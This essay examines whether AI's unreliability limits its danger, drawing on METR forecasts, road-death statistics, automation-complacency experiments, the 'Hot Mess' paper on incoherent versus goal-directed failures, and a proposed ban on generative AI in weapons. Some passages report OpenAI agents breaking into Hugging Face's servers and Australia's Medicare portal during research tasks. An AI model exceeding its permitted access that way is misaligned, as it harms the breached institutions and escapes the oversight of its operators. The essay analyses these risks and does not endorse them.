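In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that progress had sped up, so she forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. In March, seven weeks after making her forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

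In November, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours, which is at the top of her original range and well under half of her revised guess. The comparison is imprecise because METR had changed its tasks by then and the year was not over. So far, though, her original forecast seems to have underestimated progress and her revision to have overestimated it, as one would expect of forecasts from a short record. She had revised a year-long forecast largely because of one new model, whose horizon METR could measure only very roughly.

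Together, these results are strong evidence against the persistence assumption for AI models' test scores in the 2020s. They are weaker evidence about AI in general, because Dostert, Simon and the makers of driverless cars predicted faster progress than occurred.

### The technologies nobody counted

Most of this evidence suffers from *selection bias*, meaning that the cases in the sample differ systematically from those left out. Technologies that failed and disappeared seldom leave enough data to study.

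The effect can be large. Suppose 100 new technologies all fail often at first, and 20 become reliable while the other 80 vanish. If historians find good records for 18 of the successes but only 8 of the failures, about 69% of the technologies in their sample will have overcome their early faults, although the true figure is 20%.

Both studies of costs have this problem. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find data for, but required at least ten unbroken years of figures for both cost and production, so a product that failed after three years could not qualify. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and American corn. They chose these using the full record, including years after many of the dates from which they made their forecasts. A real forecaster would not have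 known which technologies to leave out. The two studies are therefore a good guide to how steadily costs keep falling once they have started to, but they don't estimate how many new technologies reach that stage.

Studies of expert forecasts have a different gap. Kott and Perconti checked whether predicted technologies had arrived but did not count technologies that arrived without any of their sources predicting them. They say this may be a far more profound limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts, because an army that fails to foresee a weapon may be as badly off as one that prepares for the wrong weapon.

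People also remember mistaken predictions of failure better than correct ones. Writers still quote the newspaper that put flight a million years away, because the Wrights proved it wrong within ten weeks. Few people quote those who doubted the many other flying machines of the period, most of which never flew.

Technologies that survived may be the fairer comparison for one that companies are still paying to improve, since many of the others stopped improving when their funding ended. But it is hard to tell early on how long funding will last. Rigid airships, for example, had wealthy backers and government orders for more than 30 years.

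## How greater reliability can increase harm

In the earlier formula for danger, a lower error rate (e) reduces the harm from a technology's failures if the number of uses (N) and the harm done by each failure (F) stay the same. But people use a reliable technology more, and they may stop watching for the failures that remain. If the technology also does harm when it works (S), as a weapon does, fewer errors can directly increase the harm.

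### Deaths per mile and total deaths on the road

In 1909 Americans drove about 2.6 billion miles and 1,174 people died in traffic, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). That was 45.3 deaths per 100 million miles, the highest rate since its figures begin in 1900. By 1972 the rate had fallen to 4.4, but Americans drove 486 times as far as in 1909, and 55,600 people died, more than in any other year.

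| Period | Yearly growth in miles driven | Yearly fall in deaths per mile | Deaths, first and last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 to 1960 | 11.7% | 4.2% | 1,174 and 36,399 |
| 1960 to 1972 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 36,399 and 55,600 |
| 1972 to 1982 | 2.4% | 4.6% | 55,600 and 43,945 |
| 1982 to 2024 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 43,945 and 39,254 |

Total traffic deaths fall only when deaths per mile fall faster than driving grows. This rarely happened before the 1970s, apart from some years of depression and war. After 1972 driving grew more slowly, and for a decade deaths per mile fell about four times as fast as they had in the 1960s.

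CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), a review by the federal public health agency, credits safer driving to two 1966 laws that let the government set safety standards for vehicles and roads. Carmakers added seat belts and energy-absorbing steering wheels, and road builders put up guardrails and barriers between opposing lanes. States later required people to wear seat belts, and use rose from about 11% in 1981 to 68% in 1997. In 1974, road deaths fell by about 9,000, or 16%, although people drove only 2% less. An oil shortage had led Congress to impose a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and slower driving probably explains much of the drop.

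Between 1941 and 1943, when the US government rationed petrol and tyres, traffic deaths fell 40%. Nearly all of the fall came from people driving less, since the death rate per mile hardly changed. More driving can also cancel out an improvement in safety. Almost exactly the same number of people died in 1992 and 2024, although the rate per mile was a third lower in 2024. PBS points out that an American's chance of dying in traffic was about the same in 1997 as in 1921.

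These figures don't show that safer driving caused the extra deaths. Cars became cheaper, roads improved and suburbs spread, so people would have driven much more anyway. A lower death rate raises total deaths only if it causes a more than proportionate increase in use. If deaths per mile halve, for example, that improvement must lead people to drive more than twice as far. Nobody has shown that safer driving had such a large effect. Still, at the 1909 death rate, driving in 1972 would have caused about 571,000 deaths. The public would surely have restricted driving long before deaths reached that level, so some of the growth in driving did depend on the lower rate.

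### People who stop checking

Many systems rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simple simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The system caught a constant share of the faults for some volunteers, while for others it alternated between good and bad performance. Volunteers with the constant system noticed about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those with the varying system. When watching the engine was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures.

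A fall in detection like this can outweigh an improvement in the machine. Suppose a machine gets 10% of cases wrong and its operator catches 82% of the errors, so 1.8% of cases end in an uncaught error. If the machine's error rate halves but the operator now catches only 33% of the errors, the share of cases that end in an uncaught error rises to about 3.4%.

That experiment varied the consistency of the automation rather than its quality. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested the effect of quality more directly, in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Those given a better AI to help them assess job applications put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those given a worse one.

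Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from them. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small, and real patients provide more clues than a written case, but doctors in a busy clinic may have less time to check the advice.

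Unreliable machines can also make their operators less watchful. An operator who gets many false alarms may start to ignore them or be too overloaded to question anything. People are probably most watchful when a machine fails often enough to keep them alert but not so often that they give up. This is a problem for plans to make AI agents safe by having a person approve each action, because improvements in the agents will make that person less careful.

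### Reliable tools in the wrong hands

On 11 September 2001 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with four airliners that were in good working order. The reliability that protects passengers from accidents could not protect them from people who wanted to crash. A weapon's user intends harm, so any improvement in reliability serves that user directly. A more accurate weapon can also spare bystanders, but only if its user wants to spare them. By 1945, for example, RAF Bomber Command could hit an oil refinery, but it still burned the centre of Dresden.

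It is hard to improve the good uses of a general-purpose tool such as an AI model without also improving the bad ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to scan social media, pick out employees of a company, write each a personal email and exploit the accounts of those who fall for it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud. If the four steps succeed independently, raising each step's success rate from 80% to 95% raises the whole attack's success rate from 41% to 81%.

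Defenders get the better tools as well. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs have long been able to find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download these programs, and they ended up mainly helping defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was rough, and that for a while teenagers could bring down leading websites. They also think that schools, hospitals and power grids, which are poorly defended, will be at real risk from AI. The harm from misuse of more reliable AI therefore depends a lot on whether these institutions improve their defences before attackers reach them.

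### The case that unreliability buys time

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless make a good case that AI's errors limit its danger. They expect AI's effects to take decades, partly because people are slow to trust an error-prone system with anything important. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. Safety was a major reason, since it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave outside the tests.

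They also argue that people give a system more responsibility only after it has proved reliable. If someone sends a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and regulators can penalize those mistakes where the market doesn't. Waymo, the most cautious of the main self-driving companies, outlasted Cruise and Uber. On this view, society has time to adapt because the errors appear while the stakes are still low.

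This argument is much better than inferring safety directly from errors, because it explains how errors lead people to limit a technology's use. It fits the history of driverless cars well. But like Borella's argument about nuclear plants, it works only if the people in charge know the error rate and suffer from the mistakes. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how that can fail. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alerts. Its unreliability didn't delay adoption, because the hospitals discovered it only after they had started using the tool.

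Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology, so *AI as Normal Technology* relies on better defences against misuse. It also leaves out military AI, because much of it is secret and its dynamics are different.

The AI companies' own experiments are another gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and Australia's Medicare portal, though nobody had trusted them with either. The agents were doing research tasks and tests, the low-stakes settings where errors are supposed to show up harmlessly. Narayanan and Kapoor's main defence against this sort of accident, as against misuse, is to make the systems under attack harder to break into.

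Even where unreliability limits a technology's danger, that limit weakens as reliability improves. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper* (2026), a commentary on their tests of AI agents, estimate that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting would have to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before its unpredictability stopped mattering. They don't think current agents are on track to reach that level, and they expect each tenfold cut in errors to be about as hard as the one before.

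Reliability could still improve fairly quickly. The earlier estimates from METR's data put GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on one-hour tasks at about 7%, halving every six months. If that continued, agents would succeed at 99.9% of such tasks in about three years and 99.999% in a little over six. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so the true dates could be much later. But three to six years is a short time to rewrite safety laws and secure every hospital, and much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

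### Why flying became safer

Civil aviation is the best example of reliability and safety rising together. According to PBS, US airlines had 48 crashes in 1998, in which one person died. That was an exceptionally good year, since a single airliner crash can kill hundreds, but the long-term improvement is clear. Airlines carried far more people than in the 1930s, yet total deaths stayed low because the risk per mile fell much faster than travel grew.

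Leveson is right that reliability doesn't guarantee safety, but aviation engineers pursue both. They aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Investigators look for the cause of every serious crash, and regulators can ground a whole fleet until its maker fixes the fault. But Narayanan and Kapoor list early aviation among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

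Aviation therefore shows that greater reliability need not bring more harm, but this depends on noticing failures quickly and finding their causes. When an airliner crashes, everyone knows within hours, and investigators can usually find out why. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still can't agree on which harms the companies' algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. On the evidence so far, failures involving AI agents can take much longer to come to light than airliner crashes. Australia learned of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI reported it.

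### Scattered errors and consistent ones

An AI system's failures could be dangerous in different ways. It might blunder at random, or it might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common. They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when it repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. If a bomber's crew drops its bombs close together but two miles from the target, the problem is bias. If the bombs are centred on the target but land miles apart, the problem is variance. The researchers define *incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

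Researchers tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were, even across attempts at the same question. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but, if anything, less coherent on the hardest ones, although that second trend was noisy.

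Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent usually can't average actions that are irreversible, such as deleting a database.

The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that we can infer little about a model's danger from its incoherence score. Incoherence is only a *share* of the error, so a model that almost never fails can still score close to 1 if its few failures are random. Such a model could be extremely good at pursuing a harmful goal. RobertM also considers the results on model size mixed at best. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion unsettled. Long reasoning may also be a symptom of incoherence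 rather than a cause, because a model that has already gone wrong may reason for longer.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper's findings, calling the link between task length and incoherence extremely robust. He also argued that it is much better for failures to be random, because a model's bad behaviour is then less likely to add up over time or across many copies. That seems right, but it doesn't answer RobertM's point that a share of the error reveals little.

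The Hugging Face attack shows why measuring consistency between attempts can mislead. Fewer than 4% of the agents took part, so a comparison of separate runs would show mostly inconsistency. But those that did take part worked together for days towards the same goal. In the discussion of RobertM's post, a member of the research team acknowledged that they had measured consistency between attempts, not whether the errors within a single attempt fit together.

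The paper's most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that its tests used a training goal they believe was essentially right. If developers trained a model towards a badly chosen goal, the resulting bias would remain as the model improved. Variance and the model's failures to learn its training goal would shrink towards zero, so the mistake in the goal would account for most of the remaining error. The total error rate could fall while a growing share of the failures came from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues therefore want more research on badly specified goals.

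### Generative AI in weapons

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, treats AI's unreliability as a reason for concern, though others find it reassuring. Cummings wants governments and other organisations to bar generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon until researchers can predict when such systems will hallucinate.

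She distinguishes four levels of reasoning. Existing drones are good at basic skills, such as staying level, and at following rules, such as keeping within an area. They can't yet handle situations their rules don't cover, or exercise expert judgement when almost everything is uncertain. Decisions to fire often require that judgement. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk plant. The US said the sign was a ruse to hide a biological weapons plant, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. A model that invents facts would make such a decision even harder.

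Cummings doesn't think human supervision would solve the problem. An operator who has to sort through a lot of false information in a few seconds is likely to become overloaded and follow the machine's recommendation without question. She also points out that military drones had 30 years of development before the Predator's first deployment in 1995, whereas generative AI went on sale after about six years and had no military testing.

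Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites hallucination rates of 29% in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis, but these come from studies of GPT-4, which was far less capable than current agents. Her case depends less on the exact rate than on whether anyone can predict the errors, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ability to recognise their own mistakes had often not improved. She fairly presents the main objection to her proposal, which is that developers learn about some faults only through real use, as they did when self-driving cars braked for objects that weren't there. In response, she proposes a well-funded national research programme on hallucination, along with physical test ranges where developers can find the faults without trying the weapons out in a war. The ranges would be very expensive, so she suggests that government and industry share the cost.

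Unreliability alone is not enough to keep generative AI out of weapons, so the proposal still has a purpose. Cummings notes that the defence company Anduril has already announced a partnership with OpenAI to detect and respond to airborne threats. Militaries have often accepted unreliable weapons, including the early Atlas and the Predator, when they thought they needed them.

If researchers learn to predict hallucinations, her reason for the ban will also no longer apply, even though the weapon will by then be better at killing the people its users aim at. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons because of that ability needs an argument that doesn't depend on the weapons' mistakes.
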